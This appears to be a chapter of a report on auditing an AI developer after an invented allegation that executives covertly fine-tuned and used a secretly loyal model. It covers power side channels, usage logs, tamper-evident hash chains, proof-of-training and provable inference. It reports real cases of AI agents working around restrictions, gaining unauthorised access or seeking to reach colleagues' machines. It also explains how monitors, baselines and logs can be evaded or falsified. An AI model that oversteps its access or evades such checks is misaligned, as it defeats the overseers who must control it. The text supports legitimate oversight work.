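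These results hold only if the readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the operator's software reads the counters and could report invented values or replay readings from an authorised job. Instead, they clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU. Using five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models not used to train it.

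The clearest sign of training was the brief dip in power when the program changes the weights. Diluted LoRA was again the hardest disguise to detect. A classifier trained on other disguises caught 48% to 88% of it, and at least 98% once Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the dip. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. That would greatly delay a run lasting months, but a fine-tune that normally takes under four hours would take about twelve at worst.

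Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, came closest to testing for false labels. He recorded the current drawn by one GPU while it did only the work its operator had declared (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle), then flagged any current that looked different. The method needs no example recordings of AI training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and detected all 188 episodes of training inserted between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

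Kimpson's test used one small model with 168 million parameters and did not include diluted LoRA. An alarm also shows only that work was undeclared, since computing unrelated to AI triggered it too. The more serious weakness is that training can contaminate the reference recordings used to set the alarm threshold. When he added 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in total, to these recordings, the monitor missed every window of one hidden run and gave no sign of a fault. An operator could cause this by training briefly while the auditor was recording "normal" work.

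Meters placed further away are easier to install but less sensitive. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the whole facility's power rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. They used simulated data, and other loads with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector. The detector would not help with the employee's allegation, because their simulation of an innocent facility includes four fine-tuning jobs running in the background.

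A probe or meter can only measure what happens after somebody installs it. If the alleged fine-tune happened last spring, the auditor has to rely on readings the company stored at the time. Many companies collect chip telemetry, mainly to spot failing hardware, but monitoring systems often keep second-by-second values for a few weeks and only averages after that. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detects patterns within windows of 5 to 30 seconds. Five-minute averages might still show that eight GPUs were busy one night, but probably not whether they were training.

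## Access and usage logs: who used which model, and for what

The auditor needs records of access and use to learn who was using a machine and what that person wanted, because chip readings can't show either. These records bear mostly on the second half of the employee's allegation, that the executives covertly used a model in-house.

### Three uses, one log entry

A usage log could contain the same entry for very different uses of a model. Suppose it shows that at 9:40 p.m. on 14 May, an employee's account sent a request to an unreleased model with the screening software off. An engineer might have been using the model to fix some code, a safety tester might have been testing what it would do without its safeguards, or an executive might have been asking it something he wanted to keep secret.

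The engineer's use is ordinary internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Internal deployment can last for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos, which Anthropic disclosed as Model 2 in a published risk report.

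Outsiders seldom learn much about how companies use their models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties to disclose begin when a company releases a model, and that internal deployment doesn't alert regulators the way a release does. Stix and colleagues, most of whom work at the evaluation group Apollo Research, had to rely on a few company statements and press reports. They expect developers to reveal even less once models can do AI research, because a company would gain by using such a model itself and lose by letting rivals have it.

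Stix and colleagues also think safeguards may be weaker in-house, because safeguards often make a model less capable and a company has less reason to worry about its reputation when only employees see the failures. Researchers already use "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request. Access might extend to the whole company, to selected teams, only to its leaders, or to the chief executive alone. The last arrangement is close to what the employee describes, but they offer it as a possibility and cite no company that does it.

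Authorised testing is another innocent reason for a model to run without safeguards. Some of Anthropic's models were "intentionally running without cyber safeguards" for evaluations when they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), normally without internet access, to state in every prompt what the model may and may not touch, and to monitor the run continuously. It follows the same practices internally. A genuine cyber evaluation should therefore have a written scope, a sandbox and results, which covert use will lack unless somebody creates them as cover.

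### What each record shows

A model registry is a company's catalogue of its models. A good entry gives the hash of the weights, the parent model, the owner, the approved uses and the addresses where the model runs. Registries are small, so companies can keep them indefinitely. But a model appears in the registry only if somebody enters it. According to Stix and colleagues, some organisations appear to let employees fine-tune models for themselves, which produces variants that are hard to track. An auditor can start by comparing the registry with what the company has published. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has an appendix listing all Claude models by release date, and the company's registry should contain every one.

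Serving settings determine which weights, system prompt and screening are used at each address, and whether the platform stores the conversations. The history of these settings may go back years if engineers keep them in version control, but only the current values may remain if engineers edit them on the live system.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic mistakenly let contractors who gave feedback on its models use them with the filters against biological weapons off. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filter would have flagged, so Anthropic could only learn from the raw conversations whether anyone had asked for help with a weapon. It later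 had Claude Sonnet 5 read them, checked 62 flagged conversations by hand and found none that gave an attacker usable help. An auditor who finds no safety alerts from the executives' accounts should therefore check that the alerts were on.

Sign-in logs usually record the account, time, device and network address. Permission logs record who gained or lost access and who granted it, and they are often kept longer. Okta, a widely used sign-in service, keeps its log for 90 days unless the customer copies it elsewhere, while Google Cloud keeps its record of administrators' changes for 400 days.

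A server has to read a model's weights from storage when it starts, so the storage log can show when an unlisted model went into service, even if nobody logged the requests to it. The log can also show a person copying the file. But Amazon's and Google's cloud storage services don't log reads of individual files unless the customer turns that on, and Google deletes those entries after 30 days by default. Anthropic reports that it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, which also gives an auditor fewer accounts to ask about.

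Request metadata is what the platform records about a request apart from its text, such as the account, the time, the model and the number of tokens in and out. Companies use it for billing and planning, so they may keep it for a year or more. It can reveal patterns of use, though it can't establish their purpose. Evaluations tend to produce thousands of similar requests in quick succession, whereas a person sends one, reads the answer and sends another a few minutes later.

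Stored prompts and outputs are the best evidence of what a model was used for, but companies often delete them first because they take up a lot of space and contain many secrets. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for all traffic on its Mythos-class models, according to a passage from its support site quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. It isn't clear whether that rule also covers the company's own staff. Copies of deleted prompts and outputs may survive elsewhere, such as in a chat program's history or a document where an executive pasted an answer.

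### What the company's own monitoring would catch

Companies can store a conversation without anyone reading it, so the auditor should ask separately what they log and what they monitor. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Anthropic's August 2026 account of its monitoring system, in which AI models read samples of employees' traffic after the fact. One monitor reads both prompts and outputs, and covers 25% of the exchanges in which a common coding agent might take an impactful action, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. Another reads only outputs and covers the most common agent programs more fully. rud.is (2026) adds that about half of the tokens from agent programs reach the first monitor at some point. Researchers then review around 50 sessions a week by hand. Anthropic leaves some non-coding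 use out of this monitoring but logs most of it.

Anthropic designed the system mainly to detect an AI agent that does damage on its own initiative. The executives in the invented case would more likely be holding plain conversations. Suppose they sent 2,000 requests and their company monitored a random 0.02% of such traffic:

chance of sampling at least one request = 1 − 0.9998^2000 ≈ 33%

Anthropic's monitors flag behaviour such as violating the user's intent, weakening security or sabotaging a task. A model that loyally advises its user may do none of these, so the absence of alerts is weak evidence that nothing happened, and the auditor should ask for the logs themselves.

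An unreleased OpenAI model worked around restrictions during limited internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, then restored it with a new monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. If the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Alerting the user makes sense when the agent is misbehaving, but in the invented case that user would be one of the executives.

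Stored records can also go unread. A letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office notes that the earliest of the company's evaluation incidents happened in April 2026 and that Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July. The evidence had been in its files for about three months by then. An auditor might find the executives' conversations in a log that nobody had reason to open.

### Testing the allegation

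The auditor at the invented company starts by listing every endpoint, or network address where a model answers requests. The serving platform can produce this list, but anybody hiding a model would try to keep it off the platform. The auditor therefore also looks for programs that have loaded weights onto GPUs, and for machines that exchange traffic with employees' laptops but aren't on any list. One search would probably miss a model that runs for an hour a week, so the auditor repeats the search without notice and reads the history of past deployments.

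One endpoint can serve several models. Common serving programs can hold a base model in memory with many adapters and apply the adapter named in each request. The company's main endpoint could therefore give most employees the ordinary model and executives the loyal one. To rule this out, the auditor needs a list of the adapters on each server and any rules that send particular accounts to a different model.

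Suppose the search finds 412 combinations of model and adapter, and the hashes of 397 match entries in the registry. Engineers say 14 of the other 15 come from temporary debugging servers, and the servers' job records support this. The last is the company's main model with an unregistered adapter, running with screening and conversation storage turned off.

The permission log lists five people who can use the model: three executives, an assistant and an engineer. The metadata shows about 2,000 requests since February, mostly in the evening and a few minutes apart. The auditor needs both records, because some of the five may never have used the model and someone else may have had permission earlier.

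The company now says this was a safety test. The auditor asks for the plan and checks whether it was written before the first request, covers this endpoint and includes a reason for the executives' involvement. Someone on the safety team should know about the test and have results from it. A plan written the week the auditor arrived would count against the company. Even a genuine plan might cover only part of the use. If it called for 200 prompts, the auditor would still have to account for about 1,800 requests.

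The next step would be to read the conversations, but the platform didn't keep them. Only this endpoint's text is missing, and it is missing for every date, so somebody probably chose not to store it. If the text had expired, text from other endpoints for the same weeks should be missing too. The settings history may show who made that choice and when. The choice could have been innocent, since a company might turn off storage for work on a lawsuit or an acquisition. The auditor should find out whether other teams with equally sensitive work had the same setting.

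| What the auditor finds | Effect on the claim of covert use |
|---|---|
| An unregistered model that only the executives used, no test plan, and stored requests on matters they hid from the board | Strongly supports it |
| The same model and users, but storage turned off for that endpoint alone | Supports a secret arrangement; leaves its purpose open |
| A dated test plan that matches the requests, with results that the safety team used | Weakens it for that endpoint |
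| Every model registered, logs covering the whole period, and ordinary requests from the executives | Weakens it for the company's own systems |
| Logs expired, or the executives' accounts exempt from them | Leaves it open |

If the executives are instead using the company's ordinary, registered model with an exemption from screening, every endpoint will match the registry, so the auditor should also pull the executives' requests to registered models.

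### When the account isn't a person

The model's log may attribute all 2,000 requests to a service account, which belongs to a program. This can happen if the executives type their questions into a web page that forwards them to the model. The auditor then needs the page's own sign-in records. If there are none, the auditor can compare times. If one executive's laptop connected to the page just before each of 300 requests and no other laptop did, that would be good evidence that he sent them. If several people share a password, the company's password store may show who retrieved it. Sometimes the records can only narrow the user down to five people.

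Agents make attribution harder still. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reports about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. An agent can start other agents, so a request may be several steps removed from anything a person typed. OpenAI describes an agent that noticed a resource was missing and began to explore other machines assigned to its owner. The agent also tried, without good reason and without success, to reach other employees' machines. A log that recorded only the owner's account would have made it look as though that employee was trying to get into colleagues' machines.

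A company can largely avoid this problem by giving each agent its own identity and recording, with every request, the agent and the person it was working for. The auditor can then follow the chain back to the first human instruction. An engineer might have told an agent to find out why a server was slow, and the agent might have come across the unregistered model and sent it a test message without her knowledge. A single such request is weak evidence against her, but months of requests with answers she opened and used would be much stronger.

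An AI system may instead have set up the endpoint on its own. Anthropic's April alignment risk update (2026) lists "persistent rogue internal deployment" among its risk pathways, meaning that an AI system keeps itself running inside the company without authorisation. Anthropic argues in its August report that it would catch this, but thezvi finds the argument weak. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor would trace the session that started the server and check whether a person had requested the server.

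### Use that the logs miss

Administrators can often change what the logs record, and some may be exempt from logging. The monitoring described in Anthropic's August report covers "most internal users", and the company concedes there are "some simple ways to disable monitoring". According to rud.is, only the unredacted version describes these weaknesses, so an auditor with inside access should ask for that version. A METR staff member who tested the system found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

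At the invented company, the auditor should list every account exempt from logging, the reason for the exemption and who approved it. Other records may still cover those accounts. For example, storage reads, network traffic and chip telemetry could together show that an administrator's laptop was connected to a running model for six hours, even if the request log is empty.

The executives could also have copied the model to a machine outside the company, in which case the last trace in the company's logs might be one large read from storage. An adapter is useless without the model it modifies, so they would need the full model too. A 300-megabyte adapter would cross a one-gigabit connection in under three seconds, but a 70-billion-parameter model, at 140 gigabytes, would take about 19 minutes, and a transfer of that size is easier to spot. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block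 all outbound traffic by default. At a company with that policy, anyone sending weights out over the network would normally need an exception, and the auditor can check who received one.

The company's logs could be complete and accurate and still contain no record of what the executives asked if someone carried the weights out on a disk, or if the executives started from a model that anyone can download, like the Qwen models that Lamerton and Roger used.

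### Conversations the executives want to keep private

The executives may object that their conversations are private or protected by legal privilege, which covers a client's confidential communications with a lawyer. Metadata and permission logs may be enough to establish that the unregistered model exists, who used it and how often, without the auditor reading any conversations.

For the text itself, the company and the auditor could appoint an outside lawyer to read it and answer questions agreed in advance, such as whether any request concerned hiding information from the board. To assess whether models scheme, or covertly pursue goals of their own, Apollo Research proposes a similar arrangement in which a third party reviews sensitive internals and reports only its conclusion. An AI model could read everything first, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with the contractors' conversations, and the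 lawyer could check whatever it flagged. The agreed questions may be too narrow. A lawyer asked only about the board would not report requests for help breaking into a rival's network, so the list should include a question about any use that the company's rules prohibit.

The auditor can also test a claim of privilege against the metadata. In American lawsuits, a party that withholds documents as privileged normally has to list them in enough detail for the other side to assess the claim. If the executives provide a similar list, the auditor can compare its dates and names with those of the 2,000 requests. If no lawyer ever used the model or received anything it wrote, it would be hard to believe that all the requests were part of seeking legal advice.

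## How altered and fabricated records are detected

An auditor can check the executives' list of privileged conversations against the platform's metadata, but this works only if the metadata is genuine. The company keeps both, so the auditor also has to consider whether somebody has tampered with them.

### Never made, deleted, altered or invented

A record can be wrong in four ways, and each needs a different test. Suppose the alleged fine-tune ran on the night of 3 March.

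| What is wrong | In the invented case | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Never made | The job ran outside the scheduler, so no entry exists | Traces of the run in systems that somebody else maintains |
| Deleted | The scheduler logged the job, and an administrator removed the entry | Gaps in the job numbers; backups; copies or hashes outside the company |
| Altered | The entry survives, but under another user's name | An earlier copy or hash of the same entry |
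| Invented | The company produces papers for a safety study that nobody carried out | Effects the study should have had; old backups that ought to contain the papers |

All four can have innocent explanations. Logging may have been switched off for maintenance, a retention rule may have deleted the entry, an administrator may have corrected a mistake, or a researcher may have written up a real study months late, from memory. The auditor can use the test to find out what happened to the record, but someone still has to explain why.

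### When the suspect runs the logs

Suppose the executive who ordered the fine-tune has administrator rights over every system in the company, including the backups. He can falsify the records in the scheduler, the storage log and the code server. Could auditors still find evidence that contradicts his version?

Auditors may be able to detect records altered by a company's administrator by comparing them with copies that left the company before he had a reason to change them, or with records he never controlled, such as a cloud provider's invoices or files on a former engineer's laptop. People may also remember what happened. If the model still exists, auditors can check whether its weights are consistent with the recorded training data, because training on a particular dataset produces particular weights, apart from some noise, and no administrator can change that relationship.

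If whoever falsified the records also deleted the model and the data, and nobody outside the company ever held a trace of them, an employee's account may be the only evidence left to contradict the records. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping logs that their own administrators can't secretly rewrite.

### A log that reveals changes

A tamper-evident log can use the same kind of chain as Git, in which each hash depends on the one before. For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 31, add the job's GPU-hours and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from 500.

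| Entry | GPU-hours | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 31 × 500 + 24 = 15,524 | 524 |
| 2 | 29 | 31 × 524 + 29 = 16,273 | 273 |
| 3 | 22 | 31 × 273 + 22 = 8,485 | 485 |

Somebody then changes the second entry from 29 GPU-hours to 5. The auditor recomputes the chain from the start.

| Entry | GPU-hours now | Stored hash | Recomputed hash | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 524 | 524 | Yes |
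| 2 | 5 | 273 | 249 | No |
| 3 | 22 | 485 | 741 | No |

The third entry fails even though nobody changed it, because its hash depends on the second. All the entries before the change still match, so the auditor also learns where the alteration starts. Deleting the second entry would break the chain too, because the third entry's hash would then come out as 266.

The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so anyone could find another entry with the same hash. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

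As with Git, whoever controls the log can also store the new hashes, 249 and 741, and make the altered chain consistent. The auditor can detect the change only if someone outside the company has recorded that the latest hash was 485. Nobody can learn anything useful about the entries from that number, so the company risks little by sending it to a law firm, a regulator or the auditor. Sending it to two or three of them is safer, in case one is too close to the executives.

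An entry is not protected until the company sends the next hash to an outside party. If the company sends one at midnight, an administrator has ten hours to change an entry made at 2 p.m. Sending a hash every hour would cut this to an hour at most.

### Hash trees and trusted timestamps

To check a chain, the auditor has to read all of it, which is slow when there are ten million entries and awkward when most of them are confidential. A hash tree avoids this. The company hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains, which it sends outside the company.

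If a log has eight entries, the company can prove that the fifth is in the tree by handing over that entry and three hashes: one for the sixth entry, one for the seventh and eighth together, and one for the first four. The auditor combines them in order and should arrive at the root. A log of ten million entries needs only 24 hashes. The auditor can therefore confirm a single job without seeing the others. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests a hash tree for training data so that a developer could reveal only the documents a checker needs. A similar calculation can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order.

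A trusted timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, and the file could be years older. To establish an earliest date too, the company can add each signed timestamp to the log as the next entry. Nobody could have known the signature in advance, so every entry after it in the chain must have entered the log later. An entry between the noon and one o'clock timestamps therefore entered the log within that hour.

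All these methods protect an entry only after somebody has written it. If an engineer logs the fine-tune as "nightly-eval", the chain will preserve the false name, and if the job never reaches the scheduler, the chain will have no record of it. A board told that its logs are "cryptographically verified" could easily think they are true and complete. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and conditions of validity. Here, the auditor could fairly say that nobody has changed the scheduler's log since 1 March, provided that the law firm's copy of the hash is genuine. If the company started its chain only after the employee complained, the chain can't show whether anybody altered entries before then.

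### Whether the records agree

An entry that was false from the start may still conflict with other records. Suppose the company explains an unfamiliar checkpoint by producing the file of a safety study. According to the file, researchers trained all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, using 64 H100 GPUs for three hours.

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 8.4 × 10^20 operations for the study. Sixty-four GPUs running for three hours provide 691,200 GPU-seconds, so each GPU would have had to do about 1.2 × 10^15 operations a second, which is above the H100's peak of about 10^15. At a more realistic 40% of the peak, the study would have taken about nine hours. GPUs can work faster in a less precise number format, so the auditor should check the settings before telling the company that its study is impossible.

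If the file had listed nine hours, the auditor would next ask what other traces a run of that size should have left.

| Record | What a real run should have left |
|---|---|
| Scheduler | A job on 64 GPUs for about nine hours |
| Storage | Reads of the data files, and a new file of about 140 gigabytes for each checkpoint |
| Billing | The 64 GPUs on a cloud invoice, or the same number unavailable to other teams that night |
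| Code | A commit that the server received before the job began |
| Staff | Somebody who asked for the study, and somebody who used the results |

Real work also tends to leave traces that nobody would think to put in the file, such as a first attempt that crashed or another team's complaint about the queue. The auditor should interview the researchers separately. Few people remember the settings of a run from seven months ago, but it would be odd if none of the four named researchers remembered the study at all.

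Genuine records also have gaps and inconsistencies, and an auditor can find out how often by tracing 50 ordinary runs from the same month as the study. If 12 of them have no surviving checkpoint, a missing checkpoint is weak evidence that the study's records were falsified.

### Does forging get harder with every record?

The usual argument for this method is that a forger has to make each new record agree with all the others. Five records can be compared in ten pairs, and a sixth adds five more. If each of five records has an independent 30% chance of exposing a forgery, the chance that at least one does so is:

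1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

The argument is sound if the records are independent, but inside one company they often aren't. The same administrator may run the scheduler, the storage system and the code server, and can make their records agree, so those three count as one check. The auditor then has three independent checks instead of five, and the chance of detecting a false record falls to about 66%. It falls to 30% if the administrator controls all five records.

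Collusion also weakens witness evidence, since three researchers who have agreed on a story provide no more evidence than one. Colluding is risky because any of them may later talk, as Wang and Singh did at FTX. But small groups sometimes keep up false records for years, as Bernard Madoff's staff did with records of trades.

AI has made it much easier to forge the paperwork behind a safety study. A forger once had to write the plan, progress notes, review comments and messages between colleagues, and keep the details consistent. A language model can now draft all of this in minutes, so an auditor should give very little weight to how much paperwork there is or how well it fits together. But the model can't insert the plan into a backup that has already left the company, or add GPUs to the cloud provider's copy of an invoice.

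How hard it is to forge records depends much more on how many separate people or organisations keep them than on how many records there are. One invoice that the auditor gets directly from the cloud provider could be stronger evidence than forty internal documents that all agree.

### Repeating the training

The auditor can also test a training record by repeating some of the training. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues used this idea in a method called proof-of-learning, which was meant to let someone who claimed to own a model show that they had trained it. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), the developer has to record a series of checkpoints, the data items that led to each one, and extra information such as the state of the optimiser (the part of the program that decides how far to move each weight). The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training on the listed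 data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The two will not match exactly, because of small unavoidable variations in how the hardware calculates. The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues give the measure as:

error = distance between the retrained and reported checkpoints / average distance that the two moved from their shared starting point

If both moved about 10 units and ended up 0.5 apart, the error is 5%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is no larger than honest repetitions usually produce.

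Other researchers soon showed that the early schemes could be defeated. Choi and colleagues then took on a harder problem, which they called proof-of-training-data. Proof-of-learning only had to withstand people who wanted to use less computation than the original training took. A company hiding what it trained on might be willing to use more, so the new method was meant to withstand anyone with a feasible amount of computation.

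Choi and colleagues have the developer hand over the kind of training transcript that Shavit had proposed. Their verifier repeats only a few segments of the training run and checks the rest with two tests that need less computing. They point out that a government that repeated the whole run for every model would need as much computing as all the developers put together.

One of these relies on short-term memory. A model's loss on a piece of text measures how badly the model predicts it, and the test compares losses:

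memorisation of an item = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on the item

A model's memorisation of an item rises sharply just after it trains on that item, then fades. Each checkpoint should therefore show the strongest memorisation of the data listed immediately before it in the training record, and a fabricated checkpoint generally won't. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in public models of up to a billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training.

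The other test ties the run to one exact dataset. Before training, the developer hashes every data item, hashes the list of results together with a random number, and uses the final value to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. If somebody later swaps even one document in the declared dataset, the hash implies a completely different order, which won't fit the checkpoints. With a sample of 1% of the data, the two tests together take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. An auditor can't apply the ordering test to a run that didn't start this way, which probably includes any run somebody wanted to hide.

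Undeclared data is harder to detect, and it is the case that matters for a secret loyalty. The memory test can't look for documents the verifier has never seen. Repeating a segment of training can reveal that the declared data is incomplete. When Choi and colleagues added computer code amounting to 5% of the data in one segment, the retrained checkpoint differed from the reported one by more than honest repetitions differed from each other. However, they say their tools do not detect small additions, including those that plant backdoors, and do not work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance. Small additions and reinforcement learning are two of the most likely ways to put a secret loyalty into a company's main model.

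A separate small fine-tune that takes 29 GPU-hours is much easier to check, because the auditor can repeat the whole run several times instead of choosing segments. If the company says that an adapter came from a file of corrections about the chief executive's namesake, an engineer can train five adapters on that file with the recorded settings. If the company's account is true, the stored adapter should differ from these five about as much as they differ from one another. The test could still miss a few extra conversations in the training data, because their effect may be no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

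The transcript contains most of what a developer wants to keep secret, so Shavit proposes that the verifier hold only hashes of it. The real files would go to a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no permanent storage and no outside connection. The verifier would learn only whether the checks passed.

In 2023, Choi and colleagues judged a full cryptographic proof of training too slow to be practical and used statistical tests instead, which they called an opening proposal. Researchers are still working on cryptographic proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) proposes one for large language models that is zero-knowledge, meaning it reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

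### Attestation by the hardware

In hardware attestation, a security chip hashes each piece of software as a machine starts and signs the results with a key that the company's staff can't read. A checker compares the signed hashes with those of approved software. At the invented company, this could show that a server had started with its logging program intact, even if the suspect was the server's administrator.

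Companies already use attestation for other purposes. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, whose technical brief dates from November 2025. In that system, a machine receives the credentials it needs for its work only if its attestation matches "internal reference values". In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published what they called a sketch of a similar design, in which a server releases keys only to machines whose measurements match the expected values at every stage of start-up.

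Google's internal system compares the company's machines with its own list of approved software. This protects the service against an intruder, but not against whoever maintains the list. An outside auditor would need the list and the source code of each approved program, and would have to confirm that each program logs what the company says it logs.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation only moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer, its keys and its firmware. This is a serious objection if the public has to rely on the result for years. It matters less in the employee's case, since the executives are unlikely to have the manufacturer's help. They could more easily exploit the fact that attestation covers only participating machines, and only from the day the company turns it on.

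### Proving which model wrote an answer

Suppose the company hands over a log of harmless-looking conversations between the executives and its ordinary model. Somebody could have edited the answers, or a different model could have written them. A digital signature from the company wouldn't rule out either possibility, because Song describes a signed receipt as a statement by the party whose cheating is in question.

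An auditor can check whether a model wrote an answer attributed to it in the log by giving the same model the same input and comparing the outputs. According to Song, this works if the checker has the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed, a number that fixes the chance element in the choice of words. An ordinary customer never has these, but an auditor with access to the company's systems may have all three. Small rounding differences sometimes change a word, so a single mismatch means little, but an answer that the model would almost never have produced needs explaining.

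People outside the company need a way to check which model produced an answer without access to its weights. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and academic collaborators announced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. With FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then attach a cryptographic proof, called a zkSNARK, to each answer to show that a model with those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights.

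The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary 24-thread processor. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

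Proving an answer still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. At 1,024 tokens per request, one GPU could generate proofs for the executives' 2,000 requests in a little over five hours, and an auditor could check them in under ten hours. Checking the 133 million exchanges that Anthropic's contractors generated would take one machine about 72 years at 17 seconds each.

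FlashProve's other limits are more serious for an auditor. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, which many real conversations exceed. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use just some of their weights for each token. The answers it proves come from a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers and always picks the most likely next token, whereas companies normally serve models with decimal arithmetic and some randomness. None of 192 stored answers from ordinary serving software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. FlashProve therefore can't authenticate a company's existing logs, and a failed match isn't evidence of tampering, because all 192 answers could be honest ones from the right model.

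The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree, so a person still has to compare them. The fast checking program also has no formal guarantee, although it agreed with the Lean checker on every test proof. Anthropic has not announced plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

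Two other papers from November 2026 present methods meant to be closer to how companies serve models. *Sable* (2026) covers sequences of 4,096 tokens and includes the random choice of words, but one proof takes up 134.8 mebibytes. Song's system leaves the serving software unchanged and spot-checks random parts of the calculation, allowing for rounding. By default, it guarantees only that less than half of the computation was wrong. Song, who works alone, ran its main test on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

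Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only the answer it comes with. It can show that the company's main model would write this reply to this request, but not that an executive sent the request on 14 May, or that he didn't ask a different model something else that evening. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Anyone relying on them for that would also need an account of what every one of the company's chips was doing, to be sure that none produced answers without proofs.

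## Chain of custody for records on a live computing cluster

Suppose the auditor copies the scheduler's log in October and finds the job that trained the executives' adapter. In December the executives say that the entry isn't in their log and that someone on the auditor's team must have added it. To answer them, the auditor needs a chain of custody, a record of who collected, held and handled a piece of evidence.

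A chain of custody starts when somebody collects the record, so it can't show what happened to the record before then. If an administrator gave a job a false name on Monday and the auditor copied the log on Tuesday, the copy would be false even if the auditor handled it faultlessly. The auditor would have to check separately whether the log was authentic on Tuesday, using earlier copies, hash chains and records that other people keep. Poor handling can also take away most of a genuine log's value. If the auditor leaves it on an unlabelled drive for a month, nobody can refute a claim that someone edited it.

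### The steps on an ordinary computer

The standard procedure suits a machine that an examiner can pick up, such as a laptop. Under the *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, the examiner starts by identifying every place that might hold relevant data. She decides what to copy first based on each source's likely value, the effort of copying it and how soon it might disappear. She can disconnect the laptop from the network to prevent anyone from altering its contents remotely.

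She then copies the drive, hashes the original and the copy, and checks that the hashes match. She locks the original away and works only on the copy. She keeps a log of each step, each tool and each person who has had the evidence. NIST recommends making one person responsible for labelling and recording every item, and preserving evidence if it is unclear whether anyone will need it.

ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), the international guideline on digital evidence, divides the work into identification, collection, acquisition and preservation. Collection means taking the device, and acquisition means copying its data. An auditor at an AI developer will nearly always have to copy data, because the developer will not hand over its data centre.

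### What an American court would ask

The US Federal Rules of Evidence are a good test of whether a copy of a record would withstand a legal challenge, even if the auditor's findings never reach a court. Under Rule 901, whoever offers a record must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they say it is. For computer records, Rule 901(b)(9) lets them do this by describing the system that made the record and showing that it produces accurate results.

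Authenticating electronic evidence in a US federal court used to mean calling a witness. The committee note in the *Federal Rules of Evidence* cites the expense and inconvenience of doing so as the reason for an amendment that took effect on 1 December 2017. The amendment lets a qualified person certify some electronic evidence in writing, if the other side gets notice. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates, such as a building's electronic entry log, while Rule 902(14) covers copies of data from a device, such as a hard drive. The usual way to certify a copy is to compare its hash with the original's.

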